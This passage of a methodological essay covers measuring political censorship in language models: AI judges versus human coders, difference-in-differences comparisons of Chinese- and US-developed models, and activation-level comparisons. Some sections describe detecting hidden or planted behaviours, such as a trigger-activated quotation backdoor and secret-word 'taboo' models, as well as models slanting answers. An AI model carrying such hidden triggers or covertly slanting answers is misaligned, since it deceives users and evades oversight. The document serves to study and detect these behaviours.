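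Frank compared AI judges with a human coder on the 96 answers from GLM, Phi and DeepSeek. Google's Gemini agreed with the coder 87.5 per cent of the time when they sorted answers only as made up, refused or neither. With eight categories, agreement fell to 54 per cent. The coder classed 15 answers (16 per cent) as evasive, while Gemini classed 43 (45 per cent) that way, including 14 of the coder's 15. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, classed 32 per cent as evasive.

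Epidemiologists have a correction for this kind of error, which they use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers that the judge flags, $q_1$ is the share of truly evasive answers that it flags, and $q_0$ is the share of other answers that it does not flag. In Frank's figures, Gemini's $q_1$ is 14/15, or 0.93, and its $q_0$ is 52/81, or 0.64. If Gemini flagged 60 per cent of a new set of answers, the corrected estimate would be 42 per cent.

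According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, and it carries over to another model only if the judge makes the same errors there. Likewise, a correction estimated on unablated answers may not hold for ablated ones. The coder considered 23 answers partly factual, and Gemini labelled about 15 of them evasive. If an ablation turned evasive answers into partly factual ones, Gemini would miss much of the improvement. People therefore need to check a sample from each condition.

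AI judges can mislabel even refusals. *How Alignment Routes* used a majority vote of three AI judges on 2,400 answers from each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-mini, and had people check a sample of 120 answers. For Qwen3-8B, the estimated accuracy for refusal was 96.8 per cent, but refusals were so rare that a judge that never reported one would have been about 92 per cent accurate. After correction, the estimated refusal rate rose from 4.7 to 7.9 per cent, so the judges had missed about two-fifths of the refusals. The judges were least consistent about slanted answers, agreeing unanimously on only 45 per cent of them, and nobody checked those labels against human ones.

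Luo and colleagues also found that an automatic judge did badly when compared with three human raters, so they based their conclusions about freely written answers on the human ratings. In *How Alignment Routes*, the people who checked the refusals did not know which strength of intervention had produced each answer. People who code answers for slant need the same blinding, because someone who expects an ablated model to be more candid may read an ambiguous answer as candid.

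## Comparing a censored model with an uncensored one

A censored model tends to suppress sensitive topics, so sensitivity and suppression are hard to separate within that model. Comparing it with a second model that answers questions on those topics can help. If a topic's controversy, rarity and emotional valence affect both models equally, subtracting the uncensored model's gap between forbidden and ordinary topics from the censored model's gap removes those effects. The remainder is a better candidate for suppression than the censored model's gap alone.

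Epidemiologists and economists call this method difference in differences. Suppose heart attacks fall by 12 per 10,000 people in a city that bans smoking in bars, and by 8 in a similar city without a ban. The first city would probably have seen a fall of 8 anyway, so the ban gets the credit for only 4. For a measurement $y$, such as a refusal rate, the same calculation is

$$(\bar y_{\text{sens}}^{\text{censored}} - \bar y_{\text{ord}}^{\text{censored}}) - (\bar y_{\text{sens}}^{\text{uncensored}} - \bar y_{\text{ord}}^{\text{uncensored}})$$

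### When the gaps would otherwise be equal

The method assumes that the two models would have equal gaps if neither had learned to suppress anything. This is most plausible when both models learned from the same text. In the three-feature example, subtracting the gaps of an uncensored model trained on the same text leaves the total effect of censorship training, which has a cosine of 0.60 with suppression. That effect includes any improvement in recognizing controversial topics, so even a perfect comparison doesn't isolate the response policy.

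Suppose the uncensored model had been trained on less text about Chinese politics, so that its gaps in suppression, controversy and rarity were 0, 0.7 and 0.2 instead of 0, 1.0 and 0.5. Subtracting them from the censored model's gaps of 0.6, 1.8 and 0.5 would leave 0.6, 1.1 and 0.3. The cosine would fall to 0.47 because a difference in training text would count as an effect of censorship.

Models from different countries probably differ in this way. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing models by country of origin doesn't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of training data, architecture and the developer's other choices. They also cite research showing that state-controlled media appears in training text and can make a model's answers more favourable to the institutions that media promotes. A model could therefore give slanted answers even if no developer trained it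 to.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It measured how often models that accept both images and text framed their answers in line with the Chinese state's position. The table gives the rates according to one of the paper's two AI judges.

| Models | Prompts in Chinese (%) | Prompts in English (%) | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
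|---|---|---|---|---|
| From China | 18.7 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 3.03 |
| From elsewhere | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.26 |

Models from elsewhere also gave more state-aligned answers in Chinese, although their developers had no obvious reason to train them to. Chinese training text is a plausible cause, but according to the paper, comparing one model's answers across languages can't separate the influence of its original training text from that of later training.

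The table also shows that the result can depend on the scale. The language effect is 6.8 percentage points larger in the Chinese models, but it is larger in the other models when measured in odds ratios. Two gaps that are equal on one scale are usually unequal on the other, so researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

### Refusals in Chinese-developed and US-developed models

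The refusal rates from the factorial experiment by Liu and colleagues allow a comparison between countries. Take the gap between political requests about China and those about a foreign country in the four Chinese-developed models, and subtract the same gap in the four US-developed ones. The difference in differences is

$$(86.1 - 24.0) - (22.9 - 0.0) = 39.2 \text{ points}$$

The difference is 35.0 points when fictional places replace foreign ones. More than a third of the 62-point gap in the Chinese-developed models also appears in the US-developed ones, so a study of Chinese models alone would attribute too much of the gap to Chinese censorship. The shared part might reflect the greater risk to users in China.

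Average refusal rates near 0 or 100 per cent limit how large a gap can be. Doubao refused 61.1 per cent of the foreign requests, so its gap could be at most 38.9 points, and it was 37.5. DeepSeek's gap was 79.2 points. Subtracting the US average from each gap leaves 14.6 points for Doubao and 56.3 for DeepSeek, although Doubao refused more of the requests about China.

The same data allow a further subtraction for requests to organise other people. Organising raised refusals of political requests by 27.1 points in the Chinese-developed models and 14.5 in the US-developed ones, a difference of 12.6. But it also raised refusals of *apolitical* requests by 8 points in the Chinese-developed models and not at all in the others. Removing this general reluctance leaves

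$$(27.1 - 8) - (14.5 - 0) = 4.6 \text{ points}$$

That remainder is small, and its 8 points come from only two refusals. The evidence that Chinese-developed models treat China differently is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they avoid the topic of political organising more than other models do.

Liu and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences analysis on more harmful requests. They paired 58 requests for help with harmful political acts, such as rigging elections or staging a coup, with 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between political and non-political requests was 18.4 points larger in the Chinese-developed models.

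To test whether this could be chance, they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "US" among the eight models in all 70 possible ways. Seventeen of the 70 assignments gave a difference at least as large, so the p-value is 0.243. The test treats the models as the independent units because a model's origin is the same for all its answers. They then changed which models they included:

| Models compared | Estimate (points) | p-value |
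|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed, four US-developed | 18.4 | 0.243 |
| Without GPT-4o | 16.8 | 0.429 |
| Without GPT-4o and Gemini | −0.9 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B added to the Chinese-developed group | 13.1 | 0.389 |

The estimate depends entirely on two US-developed models, GPT-4o and Gemini. A real difference may still exist, because the team dropped these two for being the most permissive of the four US models, which pushes the estimate down. But a result that reverses when two models are removed is weak evidence about Chinese and US models in general. The 39.2-point figure comes from the same eight models and should also be recalculated without those two.

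The two comparisons also measure different things. Any developer might train a model to refuse to plan a coup, whereas the citizens' requests were lawful and differed mainly in the country they named. Chinese-developed models could therefore be unusually restrictive about China without being unusually restrictive about political harm.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) adds negative controls to this kind of comparison. It asked DeepSeek and four Western models to rate how acceptable people's conduct was in short scenarios. If Chinese-language moderation affects the ratings, DeepSeek should differ from the others on Mandarin scenarios about institutions, but not on other Mandarin scenarios or on the institutional ones in English. DeepSeek diverged most on the institutional scenarios in Mandarin, but the effect was small, at 0.158 on a scale where 0 means no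 difference and 1 means no overlap. The 600 DeepSeek ratings all come from one model, so a quirk of that model could explain the pattern as well as censorship could.

### Why two models' directions can't be subtracted

Refusal rates have the same meaning in every model, but a given entry of an activation doesn't. Suppose a researcher shuffles the 4,096 entries of a model's activations and rearranges the weights to match. The new model gives exactly the same answers, but its censorship direction points somewhere else. Subtracting one direction from the other would leave a long vector, even though both models treat every topic the same way.

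Separately trained models differ by far more than the order of their coordinates, and the political directions that Frank found in Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B were almost exactly perpendicular. Any two perpendicular directions of length one differ by a vector of length 1.41, whatever they represent. Many pairs of models also have activations with different numbers of dimensions, so a direction from one can't be subtracted from a direction in the other.

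Comparing a base model with its chat version largely avoids this problem. The base model is trained only to predict text, and the developer trains it further to make the chat version, so the two start with the same coordinates. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares refusal directions across base and chat versions, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. However, it notes that base models already refuse some harmful instructions. One commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a forum post about the same finding, attributes such refusals to the training data. A base model may therefore have absorbed some censorship from its training text, and subtracting its direction from the chat version's would remove that part of the effect.

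Models retrained from the same chat model start with the same coordinates. Rager and colleagues searched for forbidden topics in Llama-3.3-70B and two reasoning models derived from it, DeepSeek-R1-70B and Perplexity's R1-1776-70B. Comparing the two derived models would remove much of the effect of reasoning training, since both have had it, and leave the difference in political training. Retraining can still shift the coordinates, so a researcher should first compute an unrelated direction, such as food against technology, in both models. If the cosine similarity between the two resulting directions is well below 1, it isn't safe to subtract one model's political direction from the other's either.

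For unrelated models, a researcher can compare projections after scaling them within each model. For instance, the researcher could set the average for ordinary questions to 0 and the average for heated but permitted disputes to 1. If forbidden questions then averaged 1.1 in an uncensored model and 1.6 in a censored one, the difference of 0.5 might reflect suppression. Probe accuracy is a poor substitute because it cannot exceed 100%, and Frank's probes came close to that in both censored and uncensored models.

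### Training one model to imitate another

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, bring two models into the same coordinates by training one to reproduce the other's activations. They call the model under investigation the suspect and the trusted model the anchor, and proceed as follows:

1. They record the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts.
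2. They train the anchor until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
3. They run both models on new prompts and measure how far apart the activations still are.

One of their two scores adds up the angular differences over all layers:

$$s(p) = \sum_l \left[1 - \cos\left(x_{\text{anchor}}^{(l)}(p),\; x_{\text{suspect}}^{(l)}(p)\right)\right]$$

Everyday prompts rarely trigger a hidden behaviour, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not that behaviour. Prompts that do trigger it should therefore score high.

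One study scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. With the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B as the suspect and its base version as the anchor, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first, at 3.6 or 4.4 standard deviations above the average, depending on which score was used. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the signal was weak, and the same group ranked in the top 5 per cent but not the top ten.

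They repeated the procedure with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, where the Chinese topics scored below average. As in a difference-in-differences design, the study compares the change from base to chat version in Qwen with the corresponding change in Llama. Controversy alone should have raised the score in both, unless Llama 2's training data included too little about these topics for the model to associate them with controversy.

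Haselhorst and colleagues caution that comparing a base model with its chat version can't distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of the later training. In an appendix, they nevertheless express "high confidence" that the behaviour in Qwen was deliberate, which goes beyond their evidence. The signal was also much weaker than for behaviours that they or others had planted in models.

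As one of their planted behaviours, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a Qwen model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without expressing an obsession still scored about six standard deviations above average. The score also rose early in training, while the model was still producing quotations at the wrong times. The researchers think the score mainly reflects the part of the model that detects the trigger, not the behaviour that follows.

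If they are right, Qwen's high score could just as easily come from sharper recognition of Chinese political topics as from suppression. Training changed how the model processes these topics, but we can't tell from the score whether it changed recognition or suppression. Comparing suppressed and answered questions on the same topic would be more informative, since both should trigger recognition.

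The method also works less well across model families. Using a Llama anchor for two Qwen models with planted behaviours required an extra layer to convert between activations of different lengths. The models' trigger prompts scored about 3 to 4 standard deviations above average with this anchor, and about 7 to 10 with an anchor from the same family.

### Features that only one model has

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare unrelated models without retraining either of them. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Their version divides the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only and shared features. Its training minimises

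$$\lVert x^A - \hat x^A_{A \cup S} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat x^B_{B \cup S} \rVert^2$$

together with a smaller auxiliary term. Here $\hat x^A_{A \cup S}$ is an attempt to rebuild model A's activation from its own features and the shared ones, and likewise for B. If both models represent controversy in corresponding ways, controversy should end up among the shared features. The features reserved for one model are then closer to what a difference in differences is meant to find.

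The researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. Among Qwen's own features, they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen, but strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. Over 30 prompts, the feature strongly affected Qwen's alignment with the party's narratives, according to an AI judge's scores, while the corresponding intervention in Llama had almost no effect. The feature appeared in all five training runs.

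These effects make the feature a better candidate for representing suppression than a direction that only predicts the topic. However, it isn't purely a response policy. Strengthening it on prompts about other countries made Qwen bring up the Chinese Communist Party unprompted, so it seems to represent the subject as well as the attitude. Another Qwen feature, for Falun Gong, had no consistent effect on the answers, as one would expect if it represented only the topic.

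A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, produced a similar feature in the DeepSeek model. This is only a partial replication because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the feature.

Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to how the models represent alignment with the party. Llama may understand the concept without a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. They make no claim about whether the feature came from deliberate training or from the training text. They also report that most of the features reserved for one model don't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and that the method can struggle to compare a base model with a retrained version, which is the kind of pair for which the assumption of equal gaps is most plausible.

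### Finding a model that doesn't censor

A developer's country doesn't reliably predict whether its model refuses political questions. *R1dacted* (2025) gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 10,030 prompts designed to study censorship and found only 13 clear refusals, mostly about Tiananmen. But a count of clear refusals doesn't show whether the other answers were accurate.

Yi-1.5-9B raises the same problem. It would be a useful comparison for Qwen because its developer is also Chinese, so its training text may be more like Qwen's than Llama's is. Yi recognised political topics and rarely refused questions about them, but Frank didn't score its answers for slant, so he didn't rule out that form of censorship. He points out that Yi's political and safety directions are nearly perpendicular, but so are those of Qwen3-8B, which does censor.

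People would need to check Yi's Chinese answers for accuracy and slant before using Yi as an uncensored comparison. If the answers are accurate, a researcher could scale the projections as described above and subtract Yi's gap from Qwen's. Equal gaps would suggest that the direction represents sensitivity, while a much larger gap in Qwen would be evidence of suppression.

### Choosing the suppressed topics at random

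All these comparisons use topics that a government chose because they were sensitive. Researchers could remove that link by choosing the topics at random and training models to suppress them. No published study appears to have done this. One version would work as follows:

1. Choose 40 topics, some bland and some controversial, that a model discusses accurately.
2. Assign 20 of them at random to list A and the other 20 to list B.
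3. Train one copy of the model to suppress list A and answer questions on list B, and train a second copy to do the reverse.
4. Record both copies' activations on new questions about all 40 topics.

The copies begin with the same coordinates, so the researcher can subtract their activations directly. With superscripts for the copy and subscripts for the list, the direction is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar x_A^{(1)} - \bar x_A^{(2)}) + (\bar x_B^{(2)} - \bar x_B^{(1)})\right]$$

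Each inner bracket compares the same questions in a copy of the model that suppresses them and a copy that doesn't. Any trait of the questions that affects both copies equally therefore cancels, whether it is controversy, rarity, emotional valence or something nobody measured. A general difference between the copies also cancels, because it enters the two brackets with opposite signs.

The second copy is worth training. With one copy and 20 topics on each list, random assignment would typically leave a standardised difference of about 0.32 in any given trait, above the 0.25 guideline for matched groups. Random assignment is still necessary with two copies. If list A contained all the controversial topics, the first copy could learn to suppress controversial topics in general, and its suppression would again depend on sensitivity.

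A copy must still detect that a topic is on its list before suppressing it, so $r$ contains this new detection as well as the response policy. A second pair of copies could help separate the two. The researcher would train these copies to answer questions on their listed topics fully but end each answer with a fixed, harmless phrase, so they would have to detect the topics without withholding anything. Subtracting their version of $r$ from the original should remove most of the detection and leave the part due to suppression.

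In the closest existing work, researchers chose the suppressed subjects themselves. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes "taboo" models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to play a guessing game about a secret word without ever saying it. One of the words is "smile", which is hardly a sensitive subject, so these models partly separate suppression from sensitivity. But they hide a single word while encouraging the user to guess it, which is very different from withholding facts about an event. Haselhorst and colleagues also planted behaviours tied to chosen subjects, but most of these add unwanted content to an answer instead of withholding information.

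A model might also learn to suppress 20 random topics by memorising their names, while commercial censorship may rely on a general representation of political sensitivity. To test how similar the two are, researchers could start the training from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The chat version should have similar coordinates, so they could measure whether questions it answers with propaganda project further along $r$ in the chat version than in the base version. A large increase would indicate that commercial censorship uses a similar signal. A small increase would be harder to interpret, because the training might have produced a different kind of suppression.
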